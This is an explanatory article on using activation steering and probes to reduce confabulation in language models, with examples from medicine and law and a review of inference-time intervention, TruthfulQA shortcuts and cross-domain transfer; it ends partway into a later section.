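# Activation steering to reduce confabulation in specialised fields: fitting, transfer and validation

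## Confabulation and the idea of correcting it inside the model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. The developer adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal calculations each time it produces a word. Researchers first used the technique to change the style of a text, and later to reduce confabulation, meaning fluent, specific statements that are false or unsupported. Reducing confabulation matters most in medicine, law and finance, where the terms are technical, some cases are rare and mistakes can do serious harm.

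One example comes from a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*. In August 2025 a defence lawyer submitted a draft brief citing "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC", with volume and page numbers for an appeal decision and a lower-court ruling. Neither decision exists. One reference leads to the middle of an opinion upholding a criminal conviction, the other to a dispute about pet store regulation. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that the lawyer had used AI to produce the citation and had failed to verify it. He had meant a real case, Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same litigation. In a previous brief, 14 of the 60 cases he cited were fictitious. The judge entered default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026),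 she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the errors.

Such cases are common. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI errors, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin attributes the errors to legal citations always having the same format, so a model can fill in the template without a real case.

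The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confabulation as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false. The term also covers output that departs from the material in the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. Most research papers call all of this "hallucination", and several count any wrong answer as a hallucination, so their error rates may include mistakes that don't meet NIST's definition of confabulation.

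### Four routes to a false answer

The simplest cause is that the model never learned the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why some such errors are to be expected even when every training document is correct. Any model that writes can also classify statements as valid or invalid, if we count as valid those to which it gives a high enough probability. The paper proves that, apart from correction terms that are small in the relevant cases, the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in classifying. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as strangers' birthdays, a classifier can do little better than guess at those it has not seen. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much is missing from it, and so gives a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts occur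 exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

That explains why the model lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for its failure to say so. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune models for these scores end up with models that guess.

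A model may also know a fact and still give the wrong answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) isolated such cases in three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked a model each general-knowledge question six times in a neutral prompt. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known and asked again in a different setting. The models then gave wrong answers for between 4% and 24% of the known facts. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained false answers, but they were still 4% to 12% when the prompt instructed the model to be entirely factual and precise. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

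Common misconceptions are a third source of confabulation. Training text repeats some falsehoods more often than their corrections, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how this imbalance can make the false continuation more probable, particularly where the correct fact is rare or worded inconsistently. This source overlaps with unstated knowledge, since the model may well have learned the correction too but give it a lower probability.

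Finally, the model may depart from a document in its prompt. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. In a smaller example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the prompt. This kind of output is judged against the prompt, so a faithful summary of a mistaken record is correct even though it contains a false statement about the patient.

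A reader usually cannot tell from a wrong answer which of these produced it. The Himmelstein citation could be a garbled memory of a real case or a filled-in template, and the court record does not show which.

### Why the cause matters for steering

Basic steering adds the same vector (list of numbers) whatever the question. That vector cannot contain the page number of a New York decision, the dosing rule for an HIV drug and the answers to thousands of other questions. At best, it changes how the model uses information already in its weights or prompt. Steering therefore has a clear rationale when the model has stored a fact but does not output it, or when it has stored both a misconception and its correction. It might also help when the model departs from a document, though a vector fitted to truth about the world need not track faithfulness to a text. If the model never learned a fact,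 steering could at most push it towards abstention (declining to answer).

Simhi and colleagues found evidence for this division, although they tested a prompt, not steering. They put a request for factual answers before 500 questions of each type. The request corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the setting. It corrected at most 3.2% of the errors on questions where the model had never produced the right answer. Interventions that supply no facts, which include fixed steering vectors, seem to recover some stored knowledge and almost nothing else.

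### Layers, activations and probes

A question about the HIV drug ainovirine can show where the vector is added. Patients must take ainovirine on an empty stomach, but *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that ChatGPT said they could take it with or without meals. If a user asks an open-weight model, "Should patients take ainovirine with food?", the right answer begins with "No".

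The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, about thirty in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total for each token, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream.

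Each layer makes its additions with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: one head might carry something about "ainovirine" to the end of the question, where the answer will begin, while another carries something about "food". A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Leaving out some detail, the computation at layer *l* is

x(l+1) = x(l) + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block.

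All these intermediate vectors, whether in the stream or inside a single head, are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many questions with answers attached, some true and some false, and records the activations *x* at a chosen place in the model. The researcher then fits weights *w* so that the weighted sum *w·x* is high for true answers and low for false ones. A standard function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to "Should patients take ainovirine with food?" is "No", so a probe that gives the question 0.7 with "No" attached and 0.4 with "Yes" has ranked the two answers correctly.

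The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three true answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a true and a false answer. The probe scores the true answer higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe with a high AUROC can still classify most false answers as true if its cut-off is too low.

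Probes supply the main evidence that models contain more knowledge than their answers show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They ranked the answers with a linear probe on the activations and, for comparison, with scores computed from the model's own output probabilities. They then paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and measured how often the correct one ranked higher, a metric closely related to AUROC. The probe did better in every model, by an average of 40% in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

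This is encouraging for steering, with some reservations. The probe had an advantage over the output probabilities because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions. The gap ranged from 57% in Gemma to 14% in Llama, so the room for improvement may depend heavily on the model. The questions were also plain encyclopedic ones, very different from those in pharmacology.

### What adding a vector does

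A truthfulness direction is a vector in activation space that points from the activations on false answers towards those on true answers. Steering replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α the strength. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, which applies the shift inside selected attention heads at every token of the answer.

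A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect on the next word. The final activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), which are the scores for the only two words in the vocabulary, "Yes" and "No". A word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so "No" has a probability of e¹/(e² + e¹), or 27%, and the model will usually answer "Yes". Steering adds α times the direction d = (−0.6, 0.8) to the activation. At α = 1 the activation becomes (1.4, 1.8) and the probability of "No" rises to 60%. At α = 2 it becomes (0.8, 2.6) and the probability reaches 86%. This changes the model's likely answer without changing its weights or adding any knowledge of ainovirine.

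In the toy example, a vector added at the very end favours "No" for every question, including those where "Yes" is right. For a single direction to favour truth in general, it has to be added earlier, so that the remaining layers can combine it with the content of the question to produce the correct answer. Only experiments can show whether they do so. When they do not, steering can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

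### Other remedies, and who can steer

Prompting changes the text the model receives. Fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, which changes the weights for every later use. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the prompt. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning and retrieval as the usual ways of adapting a general model to medicine. Retrieval is the natural remedy for a missing fact because it supplies the fact from outside, though fine-tuning can also add some knowledge. Steering cannot add knowledge, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can adjust or remove it from one answer to the next.

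Steering requires access to the model's activations. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines has that access, but a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot sees only text and would need the developer to apply the vector or provide a way to do so. The need for access also limits the evidence. Most direct tests on specialist questions come from medicine and use open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Larger closed models may be quite different candidates for steering, since Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the strongest of them store nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested and that their errors are mostly failures of recall.

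### How specialist questions differ

Researchers fit a steering direction on one set of questions, but it has to work on another. Any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift, and in specialist fields several kinds of shift tend to occur together.

Specialised fields differ most visibly in vocabulary. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* notes that laboratory reports are full of specialised terms. Such terms may produce activations unlike any used in the fitting. Rarity is a separate problem, since a rare disease can have a name made of ordinary words. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used a Chinese pharmacists' licensing examination, several models invented drug names, doses or adverse reactions when the questions were obscure or detailed. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes earlier rulings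 that AI is more likely to invent legal authorities where few or none exist. Rarity is the more serious problem for steering, because the model may have no knowledge of a rare fact for steering to bring out.

A model's recall of the same fact can depend on the question's format. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested recalled stored facts less well when a question gave the object of the original sentence and asked for its subject. This disadvantage disappeared when the models chose from a list of options. The errors in free-text answers might therefore differ from those in the multiple-choice items used to fit a steering direction.

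The source of the text also changes. An examination question, a textbook and a hospital's own notes describe the same illness differently, and a laboratory value can depend on the method and instrument used to measure it. The last difference is date. A model's training data stop at a fixed point, and *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pre-Travel Health Consultations* warns that general-purpose models therefore have no knowledge of new outbreaks. If the official advice has changed since then, the model's activations may mark the old advice as true, and steering along the truthfulness direction could make the model more likely to give it.

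## Fitting a truthfulness direction on a general benchmark

Most work on steering for truthfulness builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Later methods usually outperform ITI but keep most of its steps. Researchers also still use ITI's benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), both to fit the direction and to measure the result. *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and finance.

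### How inference-time intervention works

Each TruthfulQA question has, on average, 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers. Li and colleagues appended each answer to its question, which gave them 5,918 labelled texts, and ran LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on every text. They recorded the output of each attention head at the last token, where the model has processed the whole answer.

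They then fitted one probe for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), using four-fifths of the texts for fitting and the rest for checking. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the texts correctly. ITI steers only the K heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48, less than 5% of the total, and found that steering every head gave worse results, even at the best strength for that variant.

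The next step is to choose a direction θ for each selected head. One option is the probe's weights. The other is the difference of means, which is the mean activation on true answers minus the mean activation on false answers, scaled to length 1. The difference of means worked better, and ITI uses it.

The last step is to decide how far to push. Activations vary widely in some heads and hardly at all in others, so a push of fixed length would be trivial in one head and enormous in another. ITI therefore measures the push in units of σ, the standard deviation of a head's activations along θ. Leaving out the feed-forward block, a steered layer computes

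x(l+1) = x(l) + Σ Q(a + ασθ),

where the sum runs over the layer's heads, *a* is a head's normal output and *Q* is the matrix that converts that output back to the size of the residual stream. For heads outside the top K, the term ασθ is zero. The model applies the same shift at every token it generates. Since the shift never changes, a developer can store it as a constant in each layer, and steering then costs almost no extra computation.

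Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, with a mean of (1, 0) on false answers and (2, 1) on true ones. The difference is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so θ is (0.71, 0.71). If σ is 0.4 and α is 5, the push has length 5 × 0.4 = 2, so ITI adds (1.41, 1.41) to the output. An activation at the false mean moves to (2.41, 1.41), which is past the true mean. An activation already at the true mean gets the same push and moves to (3.41, 2.41).

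Li and colleagues used a much stronger setting. They had no theory of the best values, so they tried combinations on a tenth of the questions and chose α = 15. In the two-number example, that would be a push of length 6, more than four times the distance between the means. In the real head they plotted, the true and false activations overlap heavily, so the overshoot is probably larger still. ITI pushes true and false activations alike a long way in one direction, rather than turning a "false" activation into a typical "true" one. Whether that helps can only be judged from the model's answers.

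### Gains, and drift from the original model

In TruthfulQA's main test, the model writes its own answers. One fine-tuned GPT-3 model judges whether each answer is true, and another judges whether it is informative. The benchmark's 2021 preprint, *TruthfulQA*, reports that the truth judge matched human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers from models whose answers it had not been trained on. The usual headline figure, which I'll call the combined score, is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

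On LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions used for fitting, ITI raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers into the prompt, reached 49.5% with the same share of the questions and needs no access to activations. Using both gave 51.4%, about two points more than few-shot prompting alone. A random direction, at its own best strength, raised the score only to 31.2%, so ITI's gain depends on the fitted direction.

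ITI produced larger gains on instruction-tuned models. With half the questions used for fitting, it raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna, both derived from LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues don't report few-shot results alongside these figures, although few-shot prompting outperformed ITI on the base model.

Steering also changed how the models handled ordinary text. Li and colleagues measured this on web pages using cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. It rose from 2.16 to 2.48 on LLaMA-7B. In the usual units, that is like going from a choice among 9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 12. On Vicuna it rose from 2.63 to 3.36, or from about 14 tokens to 29. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and original models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two match.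 It reached 0.40 on LLaMA-7B and 1.41 on Vicuna. Vicuna's gain clearly came with a substantial change to the model, though neither measure shows what went wrong in any particular answer.

### Truthful answers that contain no information

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model that always gave it would have a perfect truth score. This is why the benchmark also scores informativeness. Li and colleagues found that these replies became more common as they raised α, and that the combined score first rose and then fell.

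*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) gives the clearest figures on this trade-off. Its method rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, and the paper tests different rotation strengths on the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the table, "multiple choice" is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than every false one. The other columns score answers that the model wrote itself.

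| Strength | Multiple choice (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.6 | 37.1 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

The model gets its best truth and multiple-choice scores at full strength, where it is nearly useless. The combined score reflects this, but it obscures a difference that would matter to a hospital. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 both score about 54%, although 41% of answers are false at 0.5 and 25% are false at 0.6, where far more are uninformative.

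Fewer informative answers are not always a loss, because declining is the best the model can do when it never learned a fact. But steering by a fixed amount affects every question, including those the model would have answered correctly, and a count of "no comment" replies does not show which answers they replaced. The prompt that You and colleagues used also tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, so steering may partly strengthen a behaviour that the prompt already requests.

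### The first tests on other questions

Li and colleagues also applied the heads, directions and strength they had chosen on TruthfulQA to three other question sets, without further tuning. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

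These results are encouraging, since a vector that merely memorised TruthfulQA should not help elsewhere. But the model wrote no answers in these tests. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 supplied a plausible false answer to each question, and Li and colleagues checked whether LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. In practice, the model has to produce the answer itself. Steering might make "on an empty stomach" more probable than "with or without meals" for the HIV drug ainovirine, but the model might still write a third answer, or the right one followed by an invented dose. In the table above, between strengths of 0.6 and 1.0, multiple-choice accuracy rises by nine points while the combined score for written answers falls by more than forty.

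The MMLU figure is also limited because it is a single average across subjects that include professional medicine and professional law, but also school geography and philosophy. If each subject counts equally, the gain of 4.45 points could come from fifty subjects that each improve by 6 points and seven that each get worse by 6.6. There is no particular reason to think those seven are the medical ones, but that would be consistent with the published average. Of the three sets, MMLU improved the most relative to its starting point, and Li and colleagues think this is probably because its questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's.

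### Misconceptions are only one kind of confabulation

Li and colleagues stress that they targeted common human misconceptions, not truth in general. TruthfulQA's health and finance categories cover such misconceptions. One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and another asks which great investments carry no risk at all.

The invented decision in "Himmelstein v. Comcast" is a different sort of error, because no popular belief about that case exists, and the model may have no stored correction for steering to bring out. Nearly all the false answers used for fitting are popular, so a direction fitted to them could partly point away from widely repeated claims. That would be a poor guide in pharmacology, where the widely repeated dose is normally right. Results on TruthfulQA alone cannot rule out this possibility.

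### Guessing the answers from their wording

A more concrete worry is that TruthfulQA's true answers look different from its false ones. In the original multiple-choice version, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine and offers three versions of "yes" and one "no". Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can pick the odd one out without knowing the answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% accuracy even with the question hidden.

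*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, argues in reply that odd-one-out guessing works when a model sees all the options together, whereas TruthfulQA's own scoring takes the probability of each answer separately. ITI's multiple-choice results use the separate scoring, so odd-one-out guessing does not explain them. The creators still released a new version with one true and one false answer per question.

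In the new version as well, an answer's wording helps predict whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens, and how varied its vocabulary is. Without seeing the question, the classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It relied mostly on negation. According to the project's page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a language model that reached 83% accuracy after fine-tuning on the answer options alone.

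This matters for steering because a probe fitted to such data can learn the wording instead of the truth. To test for that, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions about misconceptions and reversed the cues, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true answer was a bare positive statement. They fitted classifiers on TruthfulQA using internal representations from nine models. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 26.7% of the reversed pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance, but in 63.4% of pairs from 131 factual questions with naturally worded answers. Four other classifiers also scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, and the remaining four scored between 59% and 63%.

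Removing the pairs with the strongest cues left 476 of the original 790. Fitting on the remaining pairs raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers showed statistically significant improvements. Accuracy on the naturally worded questions hardly changed, so removing the pairs made the classifiers rely less on the cues without making them noticeably better at separating true from false.

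Namjoo and colleagues did not steer any model, and their classifiers used a representation of the whole text, not the output of single heads. It is therefore unknown how much of an ITI vector is a tendency to say "no". As they acknowledge, such a tendency would help on a benchmark of myths, where denial is often the correct response. It would also produce the right answer to "Should patients take ainovirine with food?" for the wrong reason. The improvement on Natural Questions, where answers are mostly names, dates and places, suggests that ITI's vector contains more than negation. However, GPT-4 wrote the false answers for that benchmark and may have left other cues in them.

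A medical benchmark can also have this problem. MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical research papers with false versions written by a language model. The same six features separated MedHallu's true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.715 for TruthfulQA. Anyone who fits a direction on MedHallu without checking for these cues may get a vector for the style of the false answers.

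### Four ways to change the recipe

ITI uses the same heads and vectors for every question, pushes every activation equally hard, changes activations by addition, and steers from the first word of the answer. Researchers have since varied each of these choices:

- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering* (ACT), adjust the strength to the activation and use several vectors.
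- Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (QRAE), choose heads and vectors for each question.
- You and colleagues rotate the activation.
- Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, wait for signs of an error, then go back and rewrite.

The table gives combined scores on TruthfulQA. Each ITI figure comes from the same paper as the new design beside it.

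| Design | Model | Unsteered (%) | ITI (%) | New design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | LLaMA-7B | 23.1 | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| QRAE | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 62.0 | 69.0 | 85.1 |
| Spherical Steering | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.2 | 40.3 | 54.6 |
| Backtracking | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 66.5 | 76.1 | 80.6 |

Scores in different rows can't be compared safely, because both the judges and the models differ. Without steering, LLaMA-7B scores 30.5% in Li and colleagues' paper and 23.1% here, where Wang and colleagues used a replacement judge because OpenAI had retired the original. ITI helps in three rows and does harm in the fourth, so it may not help a newer model.

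ACT runs a probe on each selected head during generation and sets the steering strength to α(1 − *p* + β), where *p* is the probe's output (1 means "looks true") and β is a constant. With β at zero, an activation that scores 0.9 is steered with strength 0.1α, and one that scores 0.2 with strength 0.8α. ACT also uses several directions instead of one. Wang and colleagues computed a separate true-minus-false difference for each question, clustered these differences, and fitted probes and vectors to each cluster.

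Using several vectors helped much more than adapting the steering strength. At fixed strength, a single vector scored 27.6% and several vectors scored 40.4%. Adapting the strength raised the single-vector score to 29.7% and the several-vector score to 42.3%, which is the result for the full method. Different kinds of falsehood seem to need different directions, so a single vector may not transfer well to a new field.

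Wang and colleagues also asked ten people to rate the answers. The automated judge marked 58.0% of ACT's answers on LLaMA-7B as true, but the human raters accepted only 47.9%. For the unsteered model, the figures were 24.0% and 23.4%, so the judge overestimated the improvement by about ten points. On LLaMA2-Chat, the human ratings showed a slightly larger gain than the judge's ratings did.

Wang and colleagues report that "no comment" replies become more common in models above 7 billion parameters, and they recommend adding few-shot prompting. With few-shot examples in the prompt, ACT raised the share of true answers on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from 58.1% to 72.3%, but the combined score for truth and informativeness rose only from 48.8% to 50.4% because the answers became less informative.

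QRAE adds two small trained networks. The first uses the activations on a question to predict which heads would best separate true from false answers, and QRAE steers the top 48. It is trained to predict, for each head, the squared distance between the average true and average false activations, divided by the spread within the two groups. The second network adjusts the average steering vector to suit the question. Liao and colleagues train it to favour true answers over false ones, and then the best reference answer over the other true ones.

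Choosing heads alone raised the combined score from 62.0% to 74.2%, and adjusting the vector alone raised it to 83.3%. Using both raised it to 85.1%, the highest score in the table, with 95% of answers informative. The combined design also learns the most from the benchmark's own answers. A trained network can learn much finer patterns in how TruthfulQA's creators wrote their true answers than the general preference for negation that a difference of means can pick up.

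**Rotation.** Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. You et al. found that activations on true and false answers have almost the same length in every layer, and concluded that the information about truth lies in the direction. Their method turns the activation part of the way towards the truthfulness direction without changing its length. In the earlier two-number example, the false mean (1, 0) lies at 45° to the direction (0.71, 0.71). Turning it halfway gives (0.92, 0.38), which still has length 1. ITI moved the same point to (2.41, 1.41), nearly tripling its length.

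A gate controls whether an activation is rotated. At the settings You et al. report, it acts only on activations roughly 90° or more from the truthfulness direction, so it would leave the false mean in this example unchanged. Because the gate measures angles from the origin rather than from the midpoint between true and false answers, it can treat an activation typical of false answers as true.

On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, rotation avoided ITI's main drawback but did not make the model more truthful. The combined score improved because informative answers rose from 58.6% to 66.6%, while the share of true answers went from 82.3% to 82.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rotation raised the share of true answers from 83.7% to 88.0%, with informativeness nearly unchanged. ITI made 99.6% of Qwen's answers true but only 68.1% informative, which left its combined score below the unsteered model's.

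Cheng and colleagues' backtracking method lets the model write without steering at first and averages the outputs of 24 probes after each token to estimate the probability of an error. When that probability passes a threshold, the system deletes the last ten tokens and rewrites them with steering, at a strength proportional to the probability. Steering then continues for the rest of the answer.

Going back was essential, since the combined score without it fell to 62.1%, below the unsteered model's 66.5%. By the time the probes detect an error, the false words are already part of the text the model is continuing. Deciding from the question alone, before the model had written anything, gave 72.6%. The adaptive strength was less important. A fixed strength, applied only after a detected error, scored slightly higher at 82.1%, though it did worse on multiple choice. With this method, a chatbot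 that displays its answer as it writes would have to hold back the latest ten tokens or let users watch them change.

### How much of the gain survives on other questions

Three of the four papers include a test like Li and colleagues', in which a method fitted on TruthfulQA is applied to other questions without retuning. ACT raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% on Natural Questions and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. These gains are small. Li and colleagues measured the same unsteered model at 46.6% on Natural Questions, four points below the ACT baseline, so details of the test set-up can affect accuracy more than the steering does.

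Liao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they also fitted QRAE on the other question sets. Fitting on TruthfulQA improved multiple-choice accuracy by 5.2 points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA, compared with 17.2 and 14.5 points when QRAE was fitted on those sets themselves. The transferred version therefore achieved between a quarter and a third of the gain from fitting on the set being tested. Some of the difference may come from learning the style of each set's answers, so the loss in real ability to pick out the truth could be smaller than the difference in accuracy.

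Cheng and colleagues' backtracking method shows a similar pattern when compared with ITI. On TruthfulQA, it assigned 9.4 percentage points more probability to true answers than ITI did, but its advantage shrank to 2.8 points on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Both methods still beat the unsteered model on those two datasets, ITI by 7.0 and 5.3 points respectively. The basic steering in ITI seems to transfer better than the refinements that backtracking adds.

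Spherical Steering has no comparable test. It reports gains on five other benchmarks, including a rise from 60.6% to 62.1% on MMLU, but it fits a new direction for each one, using training questions set aside from that benchmark. These gains show that the procedure works on several kinds of question, but not whether a direction fitted on one kind works on another.

Of these tests, MMLU's medical and legal subjects come closest to specialist work, but they only require the model to choose among given options. Liao and colleagues open their paper by citing medical diagnosis as a field where false answers are dangerous, but they tested QRAE on misconceptions, web searches and trivia.

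## Testing whether the direction carries over to a specialist field

Probes can test whether a general truthfulness direction carries over to medicine, law or finance before it is used for steering. The test needs two sets of questions with labelled answers, one general and one from the target field, and the model processes each text only once.

Suppose a hospital has an open-weight model, a general benchmark and 300 questions about drug treatment, each with a right and a wrong answer. It records the model's activations on both sets, at the same layer and token, and keeps part of each set back for testing. It then fits one probe per set and scores both probes on both test parts. With invented numbers, the resulting transfer matrix might look like this:

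| Probe fitted on | AUROC on general questions | AUROC on drug questions |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Drug questions | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The general probe does little better than chance on the drug questions, but the drug probe's score of 0.80 means that the activations contain a usable signal. If the drug probe had scored only 0.55 on its own questions, the test would have been uninformative, because the model might not have known the answers or 300 questions might have been too few to find the direction.

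### What the angle between two directions means

The hospital can also compare the two directions themselves. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

If the cosine between the general and specialist directions is *c*, steering by a length of 1 along the general direction moves activations by *c* along the specialist direction and by √(1 − *c*²) at right angles to it. When *c* is 0.3, activations move 0.3 along the specialist direction and about 0.95 at right angles to it.

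A higher steering strength doesn't improve the ratio of movement along the specialist direction to sideways movement. Moving activations a full unit along the specialist direction would take a push 3.3 units long, which would also move them about 3.2 units sideways. That could disrupt the model's other predictions, since inference-time intervention already disturbed LLaMA-7B's predictions on ordinary web text at its normal strength.

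Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 still have much more in common than chance would explain. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Movement perpendicular to the specialist field's direction is also harmful only if later layers respond to it, and we can't determine that from the angle.

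### Seven question sets

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran this kind of test on seven datasets. Three cover general facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one reading comprehension (SQuAD), one biology (BioASQ) and two mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and those from Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The model wrote its own answers, a second language model marked them right or wrong, and the researchers tested whether probes could predict the mark from the activations at the end of the answer.

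Probes fitted on one of the three general-fact sets worked on the other two, but probes did not transfer to or from biology or mathematics. The probe directions for most pairs of datasets had a cosine below 0.5, while those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call everything below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Cosine correlated only moderately with transfer (0.59).

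They then tried to get round the problem by mixing datasets. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Combining the six separate directions in the best possible proportions did not recover the seventh, and neither did a more elaborate classifier with 16 small networks and a learned switch between them. But when the mixture included the target dataset, a single probe did only slightly worse than the specialised one. This suggests that a hospital would need to include some medical questions in the training data, even if it already had a wide range of general ones.

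One part of their argument is weaker. Adding up the seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything, and Azizian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the directions are nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere. The result rules out opposed directions, which would cancel when added, but it is little evidence of whether the directions overlap, because directions that point roughly the same way reinforce each other.

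Setting a probe's cut-off for a new field is hard. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers in a field that the probe had never seen. An ordinary probe accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in a fifth of the tests. The most cautious calibration method they tried cut the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the right answers, so a hospital using it to decide which answers to show would withhold about three-quarters of the correct ones.

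### Six fields, and six kinds of task

In a second study, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six fields, including law and finance. Their classifiers use individual neurons, the inner units of the feed-forward blocks, rather than the residual stream. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributes to its block's output. Fitting keeps a small subset of neurons that together predict whether the model's answer is wrong.

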